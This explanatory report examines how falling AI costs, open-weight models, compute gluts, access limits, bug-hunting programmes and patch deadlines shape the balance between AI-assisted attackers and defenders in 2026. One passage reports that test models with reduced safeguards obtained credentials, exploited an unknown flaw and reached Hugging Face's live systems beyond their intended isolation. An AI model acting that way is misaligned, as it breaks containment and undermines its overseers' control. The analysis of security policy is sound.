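Attackers can already save more by switching to a slightly weaker model than by waiting a year for prices to fall. In autumn 2026, the testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives at $17–46 an attempt, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% at $2–3, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to get through one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model completed 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and DeepSeek's completed 21.

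Falling prices would also let poorer attackers use the best model. An attacker who could spend only $5 on each network could afford GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run in just over two years if prices fell fivefold a year, or just over three years if they fell threefold. If prices fell only because hardware improved, it would take about ten years.

### Getting more out of the same model

Cheaper tokens would make existing models more capable in practice, because attackers could afford to use more tokens. In Lyptus's test, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens more than tripled its time horizon. If token prices fell fivefold in a year, an attacker could get the same increase after that year without spending more. If prices fell threefold a year, this would take about 18 months, and if only better hardware lowered them, about four and a half years.

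This example probably overstates the gain from extra tokens. According to the agentlab-fun.pages.dev summary, Lyptus reran the tasks the model had failed, and a second attempt might have solved some of them without extra tokens. More tokens also don't help with a task the model can't do however many it uses.

Attackers could also improve their tools. ARTEX, for example, let people get more out of existing models. Developers now have to adapt such tools to new models every few months. After a halt, they could spend years learning a single model's weaknesses and building software to compensate. A human could also steer the model when it got stuck. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security, so nobody knows how much room for improvement there is.

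### Would open-weight developers survive a stall?

Open-weight developers would need money to catch up, so a loss of confidence among investors would hurt them too. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By July it was worth $65 billion, CAISI reports, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Revenue had doubled every year since 2022, but the company's value was still about 600 times a year's sales. Z.ai was already planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise money, but it might find it very hard to sell more shares if investors decided that AI had stopped improving.

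Other developers are less exposed. Alibaba can pay for its Qwen models from its other businesses, and the Chinese government might support a company it considered strategically important. Catching up would also get cheaper each year, because chips would improve while the frontier stayed fixed.

Attackers need only one of these companies to survive and publish a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. If four developers each had a 30% chance of doing so, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 76%. The real chance could be lower because a single crash might ruin several of them at once.

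A developer that survived might also stop publishing its weights. Companies that are behind have a reason to give models away, since this attracts users who would otherwise choose the leader, but a company whose model is as good as anyone's can charge for it. Governments could also block releases. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open-weight models as a fallback for countries without their own frontier developers, but warns that this fallback is more politically exposed than people commonly assume. If the Chinese government forbade new releases, most of the best open-weight models would stop improving.

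### Cheap computers after a bust

If AI companies went bankrupt, their chips would still work. Creditors would sell the chips to recover some of their money, and the new owners would have much lower costs to cover.

An H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025, or about 89 cents an hour over four years of constant use. If electricity, cooling and staff cost another 30 cents an hour, a company that buys the chip new must charge at least $1.19 an hour to avoid a loss. If that company fails after a year and someone buys the chip for a quarter of its original price, the new owner can break even at about 60 cents. In a severe glut, owners would accept anything above 30 cents, because an idle chip would earn nothing.

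If the price of inference fell in proportion, the $168 attack would cost about $84 after such a sale, or $42 in a severe glut. Unlike the yearly improvement in hardware, this drop would happen only once. The lower price would last until the old chips wore out or demand caught up, after which prices would again have to cover the cost of new chips.

A bust or a deliberate halt would also free computers that developers had been using for training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about two and a half times as much on compute for its own work as for its customers. If it had switched all of that compute to customers, it could have served about three and a half times as many. A halt meant to reduce the danger from AI could therefore make existing attacks cheaper.

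But a glut isn't certain. Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the third quarter, so its customers might have used much of the capacity a halt freed. Builders would also cancel unfinished data centres. And if a shortage of chips or electricity had caused the halt, there would be no spare capacity, and attacks could get more expensive.

### Can limits on access keep attackers out?

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform hacking within months. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, took this to mean that the alliance no longer thought it could limit powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions. Lawfare agreed, arguing that open-weight models had "closed the gap". Kimi K3's results a few weeks later show that this was an exaggeration, but a gap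 of several months gives defenders little time to prepare.

Frontier developers use that time to offer their best hacking tools to selected customers first. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to help technology companies and security agencies prepare for models like Mythos, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of customers. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) concluded that every frontier developer now has a model the public isn't allowed to use.

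Early access seems to help the companies that get it. According to a paper summarized by Mediafax, 13 large American companies in Project Glasswing disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The difference was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which were probably more similar to them. Anthropic also chose the 13, so some of the difference may not be due to the model.

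Ordinary customers get the same models with more restrictions. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it would release the model to a limited set of organisations first and to all paying users within days, so after the wider release it relied mainly on safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse more kinds of requests from users the company flags as potentially high-risk. Safeguards make misuse harder, but determined attackers can sometimes bypass them.

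A developer could instead keep its strongest model inside the company, so that outsiders could not misuse it or train their own models on its answers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 or 14 months behind American labs if they could not learn from them, which suggests that keeping the model internal could roughly double the delay.

Internal models can still do damage without an outside attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular claim that the models had "gone rogue" and blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring and begun encrypting its stored models.

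The US Commerce Department tried a much blunter limit in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Satter of Reuters reports that Anthropic had to disable a version of Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

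Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Mythos while a British hospital's security team lost access. It also did nothing about the cheap Chinese models that most ARTEX attackers used that autumn. The order shows that a government can get a closed model withdrawn within days. That power would be useful if a new model was far more dangerous than expected, but only while no open-weight model was nearly as capable.

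Chip export controls are meant to limit the training of rival models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, so few other countries could match Astra soon. China is harder to constrain. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, the controls did not stop Moonshot from building the open-weight model that was best at hacking at the time.

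The size of the best open-weight models may limit who can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 H100 chips costing about $560,000 at 2025 prices. A rich ransomware gang could afford this, but most criminals would have to rent the model from a hosting company. In 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

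Governments could therefore require hosting companies to check their customers and watch for attacks, much as OpenAI does. This would restore some of the control that developers give up when they publish a model's weights. But it would work only if nearly every host took part, because attackers could move to one that didn't. It would also become less effective over time. If hardware kept getting 30% cheaper a year, the computers needed to run K3 would cost about $275,000 after two years. Better algorithms would probably also fit the same ability into a smaller model.

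## Can defenders make attacks expensive again?

Defenders can make an attack more expensive even while AI gets cheaper, because the attacker pays for failed attempts too. Software companies with their own security teams have begun to do this by using AI to find and fix flaws in their code. But fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. By November 2026 the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Organisations that install updates late, or cannot install them at all, will probably keep getting cheaper to attack.

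### Cheaper AI against harder targets

Suppose an attempt with an AI agent costs $100 and one in ten succeeds, so a success costs $1,000. A year later, the same AI work costs a fifth as much, but the target's owner has fixed the easiest flaws and only one attempt in 100 succeeds. Each attempt now costs $20, but a success costs $2,000, twice as much as before.

If AI work becomes *k* times cheaper and a success takes *m* times as many attempts, the cost per success is multiplied by *m*/*k*. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has recently fallen five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, defenders would have to make success five to ten times rarer every year to keep the cost of a successful attack constant. If one in ten attempts on a target succeeds now, no more than one in 250 could succeed in two years. Better models make this harder because they succeed more often against the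 same defences.

Attackers can also switch to less protected targets. If nine companies in ten harden their systems and the tenth does nothing, the cost of breaking into the tenth falls from $1,000 to $200. A criminal who doesn't care which company to attack will look for that one.

### Could a program run out of flaws?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises the theoretical case for defence, which comes from a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, so when neither side searches much, extra searching mostly helps the attacker. But a program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could find nearly all of them.

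A simple model shows where the advantage shifts from attacker to defender. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share *x* of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*) usable flaws.

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
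| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, after which it helps the defender. But the defender has to find almost every flaw before the attacker is likely to have none left to exploit.

Attackers and defenders may find many of the same flaws, especially if they use similar models. That helps defenders who search first, which developers can do before they release a program. Murphy and Stone cite Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and had the flaw fixed before release.

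Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that experts could find but automated tools could not, even if a single flaw took months of skilled labour. If AI finds every flaw that an expert can find, that labour no longer gives attackers knowledge that defenders lack.

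Firefox is also the best practical example. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws that Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148, then 271 that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150. Techzine's *Mozilla* reports that the total number of security fixes rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Some of the flaws were more than 15 years old, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 highly serious. Mozilla gave the model a narrow task, such as searching one file, and let it write and run tests on special builds of Firefox. A test that crashed the browser was strong evidence of a real flaw. A second model filtered out doubtful reports before people looked at them.

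Mozilla believes that software flaws are finite and that AI will soon be able to find them all, according to Mynavi News' *AIが脆弱性271件を検出、Firefoxで何が起きたのか* (2026). But as long as models keep improving, it will be hard to know when every flaw has been found, because each new model may find some that earlier ones missed. Judging by Mozilla's own results, a team that stopped searching when Opus 4.6 found nothing more might have missed hundreds of flaws that Mythos Preview could find, although Mozilla may also have searched more thoroughly the second time.

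There is also no evidence yet that Firefox's flaws are running out. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases have contained more security fixes, and that Mozilla has released updates on a faster cycle since September. They warn against measuring security by the number of published flaws. Mozilla used to group similar flaws it had found itself into one advisory and now publishes them separately, so the published count would rise even if the number of flaws did not.

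The main objection to the idea that flaws will run out is that developers keep writing new code. Suppose developers add 100 flaws to a program each year and then fix half of all the flaws in it. The number left at the end of each year settles at 100. If they fix 90%, it settles at about 11, but it never reaches zero. Murphy and Stone point out that even security fixes can introduce flaws. They also cite researcher Andrew Lohn's prediction that AI will produce more software, and more complex software, for people to defend.

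### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can prevent many flaws by choosing a safer programming language. Rust, for example, stops most memory errors, in which a program writes data outside the space reserved for it or uses memory that it has already released. Anthropic (2026) lists the open-source flaws from its scans that now have public catalogue entries, and about two thirds are memory errors. Rust would not have prevented most of the others, which include ways to skip a login or forge a security certificate. Mozilla has used Rust for years but says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

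Defenders can also stop strangers from reaching code they don't need. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. The developers' fix made about 20% of the code unreachable without logging in. A change like this protects against every flaw in the code it closes off, including flaws nobody has found.

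### What the bug hunts of 2026 found and fixed

Anthropic has run the largest bug hunt with published results. The company scans open-source projects, and its partners in Project Glasswing scan their own software. The table's May figures for the open-source scans come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
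|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled in five months, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it or decide that it isn't worth fixing.

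Defenders are limited by how quickly people can review and fix flaws. By November, security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and confirmed 94% of those. Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for patching flaws, its customers patched over 2,100 with Opus 4.7.

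The partners found far more flaws than Anthropic did. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they verified at least 129,000 between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that this figure covers only 33 organisations, and that more than 9,300 patches had followed by October. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, although a single patch can fix several. Outsiders cannot check these numbers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without saying so.

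Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is the most detailed critic of the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or highly serious, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanner. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as minor. Garrity also counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic reports a total of 629.

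Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and questions whether the flaws are of much use to them. Defenders may instead have fixed the flaws in time, which is the purpose of the project, or attackers may have used some without anyone noticing. The criticism about severity is stronger, because if only about half of the supposedly urgent reports are urgent, maintainers with little time will fix some of the wrong flaws first.

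### The race between exploit and repair

A patch protects only the people who install it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses, though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. That same year Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a patch's release but missed one old web application. Just over two months after the flaw became public, attackers got in through that application and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone use both cases to show that well-known attacks often succeed because defenders are slow to fix flaws, rather than because the hacking is brilliant.

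Attackers now need much less time, as Mythos Preview's one-day Linux exploit showed. Patches can help them, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla saw signs that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could use a Firefox patch to attack older versions of the browser.

Organisations have meanwhile become slower to fix flaws. According to figures from the telecoms company Verizon, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American government lists as known to have been exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days.

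A system is exposed for roughly the repair time minus the time attackers need to write an exploit. If repair takes 43 days, an attacker who needs 30 days to write the exploit has 13 days to use it, and one who needs a single day has 42. Writing exploits even faster would gain attackers less than one more day. Faster repair can still help defenders a great deal, since cutting it to three days would leave the attacker who needs one day only two days to use the flaw.

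### Days, then hours

In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told civilian federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days. TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* gives the previous limit as 14 days. CISA asks four questions about each flaw:

- Can attackers reach the system from the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
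- Can they automate the attack?
- Would it give them control of the system?

The three-day limit applies when at least three of the answers are yes, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws would have fallen under it, and more than 60% could have waited for the next system update. Agencies that can't fix a flaw in time may disable the software or disconnect it from the internet (Satter, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, 2026).

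The limit is therefore less demanding than it sounds, but some agencies may still be unable to meet it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet it. Agencies had 180 days to prepare, until early December, so it is too soon to know whether he was right.

Britain's NCSC went further that month than the binding American directive, but its guidance is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh advised organisations to address flaws "within hours, not days".

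Installing a patch within hours leaves little time to test it, and a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update caused computer outages around the world. As an invented example, suppose a company that installs a patch untested faces a 0.5% chance of a $200,000 outage, an average cost of $1,000. Waiting three days to test the patch carries a 0.1% chance of a $500,000 break-in, an average cost of $500, so the company should wait. If AI raises the chance of a break-in to 1%, the average cost of waiting rises to $5,000, and the company should install the patch at once. Advice to install patches untested, which was reckless a few years ago, can therefore become sensible.

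Anthropic is also giving software makers less time to fix serious flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will publish these flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. It says that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so secrecy protects users for less time. If an attacker had a 2% chance each month of finding a given flaw independently, the chance over three months would be 6%. At 30% a month, it would be 66%.

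A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to hurry, but if they still can't finish in time, Anthropic will reveal the flaw to attackers before a patch exists. This is a serious risk, since some makers have already missed the 90-day deadline. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

Murphy and Stone divide organisations into two groups. "Leading-edge" ones, such as Google, employ strong security teams and can adopt new defences quickly. "Trailing-edge" ones run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password).

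When skilled hackers were scarce, neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble. Most weak companies escaped attack, and a year without one gave managers no reason to spend more. Murphy and Stone argue that cheap AI attacks end this protection, and that AI also turns published flaws into exploits sooner. They think it hardly matters to a company that doesn't invest in defence at all whether AI theoretically helps attackers or defenders more.

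Their paper is mostly argument, but the attacks of autumn 2026, which came after it, fit it well. Those attacks also show the limits of patching, because the intruders mostly used weak passwords and neglected systems rather than software flaws. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Better code doesn't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, would prevent many such attacks.

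Some systems can't be patched. Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* gives several reasons: the manufacturer has gone out of business, regulations make changes difficult (as with some medical devices), or the security staff have forgotten the system exists. CISA sometimes has to use subpoenas to find out who owns a vulnerable system. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* that organisations will have to replace technology that its makers no longer support. For a hospital or a power company, this can take years and cost far more than installing an update.

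AI could do some of the work that these organisations can't staff, such as checking settings and watching for intruders at night, and cloud companies could do this work for thousands of customers at once. The National Academies expect attackers to have an early advantage and do not say when automated defence might outweigh it. There is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. The National Academies stress that a shift towards defenders depends on investment and better incentives for companies.

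### Do more attacks bring stronger defences?

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that automating part of an attack won't necessarily lead to many more successful attacks, because defenders react. Victims improve their security, software makers take flaws more seriously, and governments punish attackers. The paper calls these reactions "thermostatic effects". Attackers also use up their opportunities. One expert it quotes says ransomware gangs rush to use each cheap new exploit, run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks, and then go quiet until the next one.

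CISA's three-day limit and Firefox's faster releases are reactions of this kind, and Equifax rebuilt its security division after its break-in. But cheap AI weakens some of the effects. An attacker who has paid $1 million for an exploit will use it sparingly, because defenders may notice it and fix the flaw. If a replacement costs $2,000, the attacker has much less reason to be careful. The quiet periods between ransomware waves would also get shorter if AI found new exploits every week.

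Defenders also take time to react. At AISI's estimated pace, a company that needs a year to improve its defences after an attack will then face models that can handle tasks six times as long. AISI argues that rapid change generally favours attackers because they can try an unreliable new tool immediately, while defenders have to test theirs first.

Some evidence suggests that neither attackers nor defenders keep an advantage in the long run. Mozilla says that the industry had "largely fought security to a draw" before AI. In the 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next) spread across the internet, and the Center for AI Safety attributes much of their decline to firewalls built into PCs and internet services. But that defence worked largely because it protected people without users having to do anything. WannaCry, a 2017 worm, still infected hundreds of thousands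 of machines that nobody had updated.

Even a lasting improvement in defence would not guarantee fewer break-ins. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, there are 100 break-ins. If AI lets them make a million attempts and better defences cut the success rate to 0.1%, there are 1,000. Each break-in now takes ten times as many attempts, but if an attempt costs a hundredth as much, each break-in costs the attacker a tenth as much.
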